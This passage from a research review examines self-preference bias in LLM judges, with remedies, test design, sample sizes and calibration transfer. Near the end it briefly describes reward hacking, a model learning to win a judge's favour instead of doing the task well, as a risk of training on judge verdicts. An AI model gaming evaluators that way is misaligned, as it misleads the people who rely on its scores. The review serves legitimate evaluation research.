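The excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task and rose in the other four. Averaged over the five judges, it fell from 12.8 to 2.7 points on MMLU and from 4.8 to 2.1 on MBPP+, but rose from 2.1 to 8.5 on MATH500. Reasoning looks better in these averages than in Roytburg and colleagues' summary, which mentions a rise in self-preference on MMLU. That rise appears only in the uncorrected figures, which went up for four of the five judges, while the controlled figures fell for all five.

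With reasoning, the excess on MMLU shrank because the judges' average support for other models' wrong answers rose from about 43% to 58%, while their support for their own wrong answers rose only from 56.3% to 60.2%. The judges treated their own mistakes and other models' mistakes more equally, but they became worse at rejecting both.

One possible explanation is that a judge that reasons solves the problem again, reaches the same wrong answer as before and then prefers whichever solution agrees with it. MMLU questions have only four options, so another model's wrong answer will often match the judge's, and the judge would then support that solution too. Wrong answers on MATH500 are more varied, so the judge would support its own and reject the others. This fits the average support for the controls, which rose on MMLU and fell on MATH500. Running the reasoning test with only the controls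 that share the judge's wrong answer would show whether this explanation is right.

The case counts are a reason not to rely heavily on any of these changes. Reasoning before a verdict doesn't change how many questions the judge originally got wrong, yet Qwen2.5-7B has 111 such cases on MMLU in one table and 852 in the other. The two runs must have used different selections of questions or counted cases differently. The baseline for Qwen2.5-14B's 21-point jump on MATH500 is based on only 28 cases.

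The control alone doesn't explain the disagreement between the two studies. Before any correction, support for the judge's own wrong answers rose in eight of Roytburg and colleagues' 15 combinations, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues' propensity fell in all 15. Scoring could explain part of the difference. When the verdicts from the two orders disagree, Chen, Wei and colleagues record a tie, which doesn't count as self-favouring, while Roytburg and colleagues' average is near 0.5. Reasoning that made judges less consistent, or more willing to declare a tie, would therefore lower Chen, Wei and colleagues' measure without lowering Roytburg and colleagues'.

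Pombal and colleagues found that giving newer models more reasoning effort didn't reduce their self-preference on IFEval, the test of precise instructions. Together, the results suggest that reasoning may help on programming tasks, where both studies found a drop in self-preference for most judges, but that an evaluator can't assume it will help elsewhere.

None of these experiments used uncertainty to decide when the judge should reason. Doing so would save computation. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests on MATH500, a verdict took about 160 tokens with brief reasoning and 980 with long reasoning. At those lengths, judging 1,000 comparisons in both orders would take about 310,000 tokens with brief reasoning and 2 million with long reasoning. If the judge reasoned only about a flagged fifth of the comparisons, the totals would fall to about 63,000 and 390,000. But the evaluator shouldn't use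 the entropy of the new verdict to decide whether the problem is solved, because after reasoning the judge usually assigns high probability to its final letter, even when the verdict is wrong.

### Splitting the judgment into dimensions

When a judge gives one overall verdict, a familiar style may influence how it rates everything else about an answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tries to prevent this by dividing the decision into parts. The judge picks the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), with no ties allowed, and the answer that wins at least three wins the comparison. The idea comes from psychology, where structured decisions can help people weigh many things at once, though the researchers note that this is only an analogy for language models.

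They applied the method to judges whose bias on equally good answers exceeded 8 percentage points in either direction. By their published figures, 14 of the 20 judges meet this condition, with eight favouring themselves and six favouring other models. The method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. They also report that the judges could still tell much better answers from much worse ones. The method works entirely through the prompt, so it needs no training and works with commercial models.

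A 31.5% reduction would still leave a strongly biased judge with a large bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's, for example, would fall from 30.7 points to about 21. Averaging percentage reductions also gives small biases as much weight as large ones. A fall from 9 points to 4.5 counts as 50%, while a fall from 30 to 24 counts as 20%, although the second is larger in points.

The cause of the reduction is also unclear. The researchers measured the bias by having each judge compare two answers and output a single letter, but their description of the remedy gives a different baseline, in which the judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the same five dimensions. If that was the real baseline, both versions used the dimensions, and switching from separate scores to direct comparison reduced the bias. This would be surprising, because Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in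 direct comparisons than in separate scores. If the single letter was the baseline, the dimensions themselves probably helped.

A majority vote can strengthen a bias instead of weakening it. If a judge picks its own answer with probability 0.6 on each of five dimensions, and the choices are independent, its answer wins the majority with probability 0.68. The majority verdict would be less biased than a single overall verdict at 0.6 only if the probability on each dimension were below about 0.55. In practice the five choices will be closely correlated, which reduces the amplification, but the vote still helps only if the judge answers the narrow questions more fairly than the broad one.

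Weighting the criteria equally can be a problem for factual questions. If the judge prefers the reference response on accuracy and relevance but its own answer on depth, logic and clarity, its own answer wins by three votes to two. An evaluator of mathematics or medical advice would probably want accuracy alone to decide the result. The method was tested on equally good answers to AlpacaEval requests, where this matters less.

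### Grading against specific criteria

Pombal and colleagues split the judgment further by having judges check an answer against a list of criteria without seeing a competing answer. On IFEval, this produced much less self-preference than direct comparison, possibly because a judge that sees both answers can more easily recognize its own. However, it wasn't clearly better than asking for one overall score. Judges also showed slightly more self-preference when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed all of them together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer. Splitting a judgment into smaller parts may therefore stop helping at some point.

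Even objective criteria didn't remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, most judges were significantly more likely to overlook failures in their own programs than in programs written by unrelated models.

The choice of criteria matters for open-ended work. Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria, and compared each judge's scores with the five-model reference vote. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma-4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored itself 1.5 points too high, while Llama 4 Maverick scored itself slightly too low. GPT-5's inflation of its own score is large enough to change the order of leading models in a ranking.

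In a regression, self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which take away points if the answer does something undesirable, and stronger still on some topics, including communication, global health and emergency referrals. It was comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions. An evaluator who regrades a flagged comparison with a list of criteria would therefore do better to use criteria that someone can check, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose, than criteria about how well it communicates.

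### Disguising authorship

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises the style, rewriting the answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested whether authorship obfuscation, through paraphrasing and synonym replacement, could eliminate self-preference. One of their tasks was QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test.

In Roytburg and colleagues' controlled results on QuALITY, only one of the three judges, Llama-4-Scout, showed favouritism that a disguise could remove. It gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points more probability than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave their own wrong answers probabilities of 30.0% and 33.5%, which were 6.5 and 7.6 points lower than those they gave other models' wrong answers. If paraphrasing lowered these two judges' probabilities, it would have to do so other than by removing favouritism, for example by making a persuasive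 wrong answer less persuasive.

The uncorrected figure is a poor guide to whether a disguise works, as Llama-4-Scout's results also show. The model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 27.0% against DeepSeek-V3 and 52.7% against Llama-3.1-8B, but the excess due to favouritism was 6.0 and 8.0 points respectively. Changing the opponent therefore affected the uncorrected figure far more than removing all of the favouritism would have.

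Disguising an answer works only if the bias depends on features that rewriting can change. Paraphrasing won't help if the judge prefers its own wrong final answer. Disguising has more potential to help on programming tasks, where Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference when judges recognised their own programs. But synonym replacement is designed for prose, so disguising a program means renaming variables or restructuring code without changing what it does.

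Rewriting can also damage an answer, so the evaluator should rewrite both answers in the same way and check that the oracle label, if there is one, still holds. The rewritten answers carry traces of the rewriter's style. If the judge rewrites both answers, both may look like its own work, which could be useful because neither would have an advantage. If a third model rewrites them, its mistakes and habits enter both answers.

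A judge that is unsure of a flagged verdict may change it after any small change in wording, so a different verdict after rewriting doesn't prove that the first one came from the judge recognising its own text. The evaluator would also have to rewrite the answers in comparisons between other models and see whether those verdicts change just as often.

### Using other judges or a person

Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of the largest judge from each of five model families. On IFEval, each member decided whether an answer met a criterion, and the majority verdict counted. The committee was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Further tests showed that the improvement came mainly from including good judges and, to a lesser extent, from including different families. Adding weak judges for variety would therefore help less than adding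 one strong judge.

An invented example shows why a majority vote reduces the bias without removing it. Suppose that each of five judges wrongly passes 30% of the failures in other models' answers but 60% of those in its own, and that their errors are independent. When a model outside the committee wrote the failed answer, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. When a member wrote it, one of the five votes is biased, and the majority is wrong 24% of the time. The gap falls from 30 percentage points with a single judge to 8 with the committee, but members still have this advantage over other models. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as Pombal and colleagues found, the committee will also be less accurate than this calculation suggests.

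The main test of the committee, on IFEval, was also fairly easy because only two of the 12 individual judges had a self-preference ratio significantly above 1. The result therefore doesn't show how well a committee would reduce a bias as large as GPT-5's on LiveCodeBench.

An evaluator can avoid the biased vote by excluding the model that wrote an answer, and preferably its whole family, from the committee. Different committees then judge different models, and some committees may be stricter than others. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues corrected for differences in strictness by subtracting each judge's average deviation from the reference scores, and a similar adjustment would be necessary here. They also point out that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, so excluding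 a family may not be enough.

The evaluator would send only the flagged comparisons to a second judge from another model family. The two extra calls cost little, and the second judge wrote neither of the answers being compared. Pombal and colleagues didn't test this, because their committee voted on every comparison. The result depends on how good the second judge is. If the flagged questions are difficult for most models, the second judge may guess too, but its guesses won't systematically favor the first judge's answers.

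Human review is the most expensive alternative. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* estimates that three annotators, each spending two to three minutes on an answer at $25 an hour, would cost $5,000 to $7,500 for 2,000 answers, or $2.50 to $3.75 per answer. At the same price per comparison, checking 1,000 comparisons would cost $2,500 to $3,750, while checking only 225 flagged ones would cost about $560 to $840. These figures are probably too low, because a comparison means reading two answers.

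Unlike dropping a doubtful verdict, human review replaces it with a better one and keeps the question in the result. In the example with 100 comparisons, suppose people review the 35 cases where the judge was unsure and find that its own answer was better in 15. The self-win rate is then 55%, compared with 61.5% if those cases are dropped. The review doesn't change the 65 confident verdicts, including any that resulted from favouritism.

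### Fine-tuning the judge

The remaining remedies change the judge and need the most preparation. Developers could fine-tune the judge on correct verdicts, including cases where its own answer lost, but strong judges produce few such cases. Qwen2.5-72B has only 20 from MATH500, and if it trained on them, it would be more likely to memorise them than to become fairer. Training can also increase self-preference, as Panickssery and colleagues found when they trained models to recognise their own summaries.

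Xie and colleagues' judge, ConfiLM, is the closest of these methods to the proposal because its training included uncertainty as an input. Such a judge can learn how much weight to give an answer or a verdict when confidence is low, instead of relying on a fixed threshold. But Xie and colleagues built it to judge unfamiliar material better. Their Olympics test didn't measure whether it favoured its own answers, so even a large gain on that test wouldn't show that uncertainty had corrected self-preference.

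To adapt the idea, developers would need training examples that include the judge's own answers, matched answers by other models, the uncertainty of each verdict and an oracle label. Without the matched answers, the judge could learn that uncertain verdicts are often wrong, which would make it more accurate in general but not necessarily fairer to other models. It could also learn to mark down its own answers whenever it is unsure, which would have the same effect as the one-sided rule for dropping verdicts.

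### Steering the judge's internal states

Activation steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes its hidden states. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), by several of the researchers who later developed the matched-control test, uses it to suppress self-preference while the judge is running. A common way to build the correction is to record the hidden states in two sets of examples and subtract the averages:

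v = average state on biased verdicts − average state on fair verdicts

The software then subtracts a multiple of v from the hidden state h while the judge reads a new comparison:

h′ = h − c · v

The constant c sets the strength of the correction. If c is too small, the bias remains. If it is too large, the judge may reject its own answers even when they are better, or lose some of its ability to judge.

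The result depends heavily on which examples count as biased. Suppose an evaluator collects 200 self-favouring verdicts that an answer key shows to be wrong, but favouritism caused only 50 of them and the judge guessed in the other 150. Three quarters of the "biased" average then comes from guesses, and v may mostly represent how hard the questions were. Subtracting v could make the judge act more certain without making it fairer. Roytburg and colleagues raise this concern about steering and similar methods, and say that controlled measurements should determine which examples are used for training.

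Matched controls can improve both sets of examples. The evaluator can build the first set from questions on which the judge supported its own wrong answer much more than it supported the controls. The second set can be the judge's states on those controls. Both sets then contain equally hard questions, so most of the effect of difficulty should cancel in the subtraction. The selection would still be imperfect, because some large differences on single questions arise by chance.

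As with probes, outside evaluators can use steering only on open-weight judges. They could run the judge normally and steer it only when it reconsiders a flagged comparison. This would leave its confident, correct verdicts alone, but it would also miss verdicts where the judge is both biased and confident. If a judge confidently favours its own answers, it would make more sense to steer it on every comparison that includes one of them, which an evaluator can identify without measuring uncertainty.

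## Checking that the correction reduces bias

A correction can make a judge pick its own answers less often without making it fairer. The judge may start rejecting good answers because it wrote them, or the correction may remove so many verdicts that too few are left to measure bias. An evaluator relying on an uncertainty flag therefore needs a test that could show the flag doesn't reduce bias. The design proposed below draws on the methods and mistakes of the studies so far, but it is not an established standard.

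The evaluator splits the labelled questions into two sets, uses one to choose the threshold and the remedy, and saves the other for a single final test. Zhang and Yang (2026) provide a useful example in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of replacing a judge with a newer version. At each stage, they fixed their prompts, analysis code and pass criteria before collecting any verdicts, and they list every test they ran, including those that failed.

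### Four measurements

The final test measures four things before and after the correction:

- excess self-preference, or how much more often the judge picks its own worse answer than a matched control
- recognition, or how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better
- accuracy, the share of accepted verdicts that are right
- coverage, the share of verdicts that the evaluator still uses

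A dropped verdict counts as half a win in the first two measurements, so every question stays in the calculation. The matched controls have to go through the same procedure the evaluator would use for other models' answers.

In this invented example, a judge's own answer is better in 300 comparisons and worse in 100:

| Procedure | Recognition | Excess | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
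| No correction | 90% | 15 points | 78% | 100% |
| Send uncertain verdicts to a second judge | 91% | 15 points | 81% | 100% |
| Penalise the judge's own answers | 75% | 0 points | 70% | 100% |
| Accept only the most certain fifth | 62% | 2 points | 94% | 20% |

Using the second judge doesn't reduce self-preference bias. The first judge's own worse answers win 48% of the time instead of 60%, but the controls' win rate also falls, from 45% to 33%, so the excess stays at 15 percentage points. The second judge fixed some of the flagged mistakes, but these were ordinary mistakes rather than self-preference.

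The penalty removes the excess completely, but the judge's own answer now loses in a quarter of the comparisons where it is better. In the last row, the evaluator accepts only five verdicts from comparisons where the judge's own answer is worse, and four of those five favour that answer. The excess is close to zero because the other 95 verdicts count as ties. Accuracy is high because the judge's own answer was better in 75 of the 80 accepted comparisons.

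The excess can also shrink because the judge becomes worse at rejecting other models' bad answers. This happened on MMLU when Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason before giving their verdicts. The evaluator should therefore report both the excess and the two rates it is calculated from, and decide in advance how much loss of recognition, accuracy and coverage to accept from the correction.

### Comparing the flag with simpler rules

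Even dropping verdicts at random reduces the excess, because a dropped verdict counts as a tie, which favours neither side. In the example, dropping a random quarter would lower the excess from 15 points to about 11. Suppose the evaluator instead drops the uncertain quarter, and the uncertain verdicts on worse answers split evenly between the two sides, both for the judge's own answers and for the controls. Accuracy rises to 82%, but the excess stays at 15 points because all of the favouritism is in the confident verdicts. The flag therefore removes less favouritism than random dropping would.

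The evaluator can also compare the correction with a rule based on question difficulty alone. Under this rule, the judge compares two other models' answers to each question, and the evaluator drops the questions on which that verdict is uncertain. If this reduces the excess just as much at the same coverage, then using the judge's uncertainty about its own answer has no added benefit.

Whether a method looks worthwhile can depend on the baseline. When Phalod had models check their own answers, the check clearly beat the average-probability baseline on ARC-Challenge for three of the five models. But on TruthfulQA, another baseline that needs no extra call, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, was often the better choice. Phalod also compared the methods across all thresholds by plotting the error rate against coverage and measuring the area under the curve. For Qwen2.5-7B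 on ARC-Challenge, the check reduced this area from 0.364 to 0.143. An evaluator could plot the excess against coverage in the same way, so that the result doesn't depend on one convenient threshold.

Remedies that change the prompt should also be tested against a placebo. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of a judge the same facts about each item to see whether their scores would converge. Irrelevant facts reduced the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than relevant facts did. An evaluator who asks a judge to reconsider flagged verdicts one criterion at a time should likewise try an equally long instruction unrelated to bias.

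The hardest baseline to beat is sending every comparison that includes the judge's own answer to another judge. Suppose a benchmark compares ten models with each other on 500 questions, which makes 22,500 comparisons. The judge wrote one of the answers in 4,500 of them. Judging these in both orders takes 9,000 calls, whether the original judge or another one does it. If the original judge does it and the uncertainty flag then sends a fifth of them to the other judge, the total rises to 10,800. The flag also needs labels to set its threshold, and it misses cases where the judge confidently favours its own answer.

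Replacing the judge can also cause problems. The second judge may be weaker or have different standards, and Zhang and Yang found that switching to a different model family changed scores at least as much as updating a judge. The two judges may also make the same mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that cheap decision models and the more expensive judges behind them tend to fail on the same items, which limits what a second opinion can fix. But an uncertainty flag that passes doubtful cases to another judge has the same problem. The flag is easier to justify if the original judge is much better than any alternative, or if the second opinion comes from a person. At the lower end of the earlier cost estimate, human review of all 4,500 would cost $11,250, compared with $2,250 for a flagged fifth.

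### How many cases the test needs

Only questions on which the judge's own answer was worse can reveal excess self-preference. The number of such cases needed to detect an excess of a given size is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / excess)²

The 1.96 gives a two-sided test a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 gives it 80% power, so it detects a real excess of that size four times out of five. Roytburg and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.20 and 0.24 in a check on their choice of controls. At a standard deviation of 0.23, detecting an excess of 5 percentage points takes (2.80 × 0.23 / 0.05)², or about 166 cases. With 20 cases, the test can reliably detect only an excess of about 14 points, or slightly more after correcting for the small sample.

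The number of cases required is sensitive to the standard deviation. If the test was one-sided, Qwen2.5-7B's p-value on MATH500 implies a standard deviation of about 0.30, which would require about 283 cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but when a judge's one wrong solution is compared with seven opponents' correct ones, all seven comparisons depend on the same mistake.

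Showing that a correction reduced the excess requires a different sample size calculation, because the evaluator has to measure a change. If r is the correlation between a question's excess before and after the correction, detecting a 5-point reduction takes about 332 × (1 − r) cases. That is 166 cases if r is 0.5, and 332 if the correction changes the judge's preferences so much that the excesses before and after are uncorrelated.

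A corrected result of zero doesn't prove that the judge is fair either. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points with 166 cases, and from about −10 to +10 with 20, so a judge with a serious bias could easily pass. Zhang and Yang report their null results by stating how large an effect the data can rule out, which is more informative than saying that a difference wasn't significant.

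Few published experiments are large enough. Of Roytburg and colleagues' 33 combinations of judge and answer-key task, only two have at least 166 cases, both with 3-billion-parameter judges on MMLU. Strong judges produce few cases because a case requires the judge to get a question wrong that the reference model gets right. At Qwen2.5-72B's rate on MATH500, an evaluator would need more than 4,000 problems to reach 166 cases.

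Harder questions and stronger opponents would produce cases faster. But a judge may favour itself more or less on harder questions, so the result would apply to those questions rather than to the evaluator's usual mix. Pooling several tasks also increases the number of cases, but it can hide large differences between tasks, such as those for Llama-3.3-70B.

### New judges, tasks and versions

A threshold that works on the data used to set it may fail on other data, as SCOPE's did when Badshah and colleagues moved it from an easy benchmark to harder ones. The final test should therefore include at least one judge, one type of task and one model version that were not used to choose the threshold.

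Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, provide the broadest evidence on new tasks. Thirteen judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated how likely it was that an answer was correct, in eight fields ranging from arithmetic to summarization. The researchers then adjusted each judge's confidence using labels from one field and tested the adjustment on another. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a constant, which makes it more or less extreme. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which shifts all the values up or down. The table shows how often each adjustment made the confidence less accurate, measured by the Brier score, for the eight main judges:

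| Adjustment | Labels from another task | 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Platt scaling transferred badly to the new task, probably because the constant it adds reflects how often the judge is right on the original task. Using labels from the new task fixed most of this problem. The labels made little difference to temperature scaling, and the gap between 13% and 9% could be chance.

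Neither adjustment normally changes which verdicts are least certain, so a rule that flags the least certain tenth would flag the same verdicts. A fixed threshold is more sensitive to these adjustments. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling with labels from the other tasks cut coverage from 74% to 37%. The quality of the ranking, measured by AUROC, also changed by 0.117 on average between the old task and the new one.

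Even if the judge is about equally accurate on both tasks, that doesn't show that an evaluator can do without labels. Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy was only weakly related to whether Platt scaling helped (r = 0.25), and barely related when a different model wrote the answers (r = 0.09). They also proved that unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration on a new task without further assumptions. Suppose the judge's outputs look identical in two situations, but it is right a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. Any confidence the evaluator assigns to those outputs will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of the situations.

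These results are limited because each field had only 40 questions, most of the judges were small, and the judges stated their confidence about single answers instead of choosing between two. The 1,176 transfers reuse the same 13 judges and eight fields, so they provide less evidence than 1,176 independent transfers would. Sixteen labels can improve calibration but are too few to check for favouritism. If a judge's own answer is worse on 4% of questions, a sample of 16 will probably contain no such case.

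The calibration may also fail to transfer between the models being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one calibration across models can noticeably distort estimates of their accuracy, and that it distorts comparisons between them even more. Reusing a calibration works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model's answers, but a judge with self-preference makes different errors on its own.

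Updates to the judge can cause larger changes. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the version. Some of this was noise, since the selection also changes when the same version scores the proposals twice, but the update added 12 to 35 percentage points to that noise. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one and could list their defects. On code reviews, it still told good work from bad.

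Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before anyone switches to a new version of the judge. It checks first whether the judge still separates good items from bad ones, then whether the order of the items has changed more than it would between repeated runs, and finally whether the scores have only moved up or down. But a small audit can miss part of the problem. When they compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions put 12.5% of the audit items on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the items in a larger pool.

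The audit doesn't measure self-preference, so an evaluator would have to add self-comparisons and matched controls. They would also need new answers from the updated model, because a benchmark that still contains the previous version's answers tests whether the judge favours its predecessor.

### Using corrected verdicts as training data

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to train other models, where an error that barely affects a ranking may matter more. Radharapu and colleagues argue that giving uncertain verdicts less weight makes training more efficient and helps prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get favorable verdicts instead of doing the task well. Badshah and colleagues warn that training data built from a judge's preferences can inherit its self-preference. Both claims are plausible, but neither group trained a model to test its claim.

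Filtering by uncertainty could make self-preference worse. In an invented example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, one in its own style and one in another. It is confident about 500 pairs and picks its own style in 70% of them. It is uncertain about the other 500 and picks each style half the time. Its own style wins 60% of all comparisons, but 70% of those left after the evaluator drops the uncertain ones.

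A common type of reward model treats the log-odds of winning as the difference in reward between two answers. With all the verdicts, the extra reward for the judge's style is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With only the confident verdicts, it is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The filtered data contain less noise, but a model trained on them would learn about twice as strong a preference for the judge's style. Passing the guesses to an impartial judge would keep the extra reward at 0.41, so some of the preference would remain.

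Zhang and Yang offer some indirect evidence on how quickly a model adapts to a judge. They had a model revise proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback, and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was small and each call started afresh. Revising a text also doesn't change the model that writes it, whereas training could build up a preference over thousands of examples.

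A direct test would be to train separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of original, corrected and randomly selected verdicts, plus a fourth copy on oracle labels if the evaluator can afford them. People and judges from unrelated families would then compare the resulting models. If the model trained on corrected verdicts improves much more according to the original judge than according to the others, it has probably learned that judge's preferences. The comparison should include the kinds of questions that the flag removed. For example, a model trained only on the quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench verdicts that SCOPE accepted would learn nothing from the rest, which include most of the close decisions.
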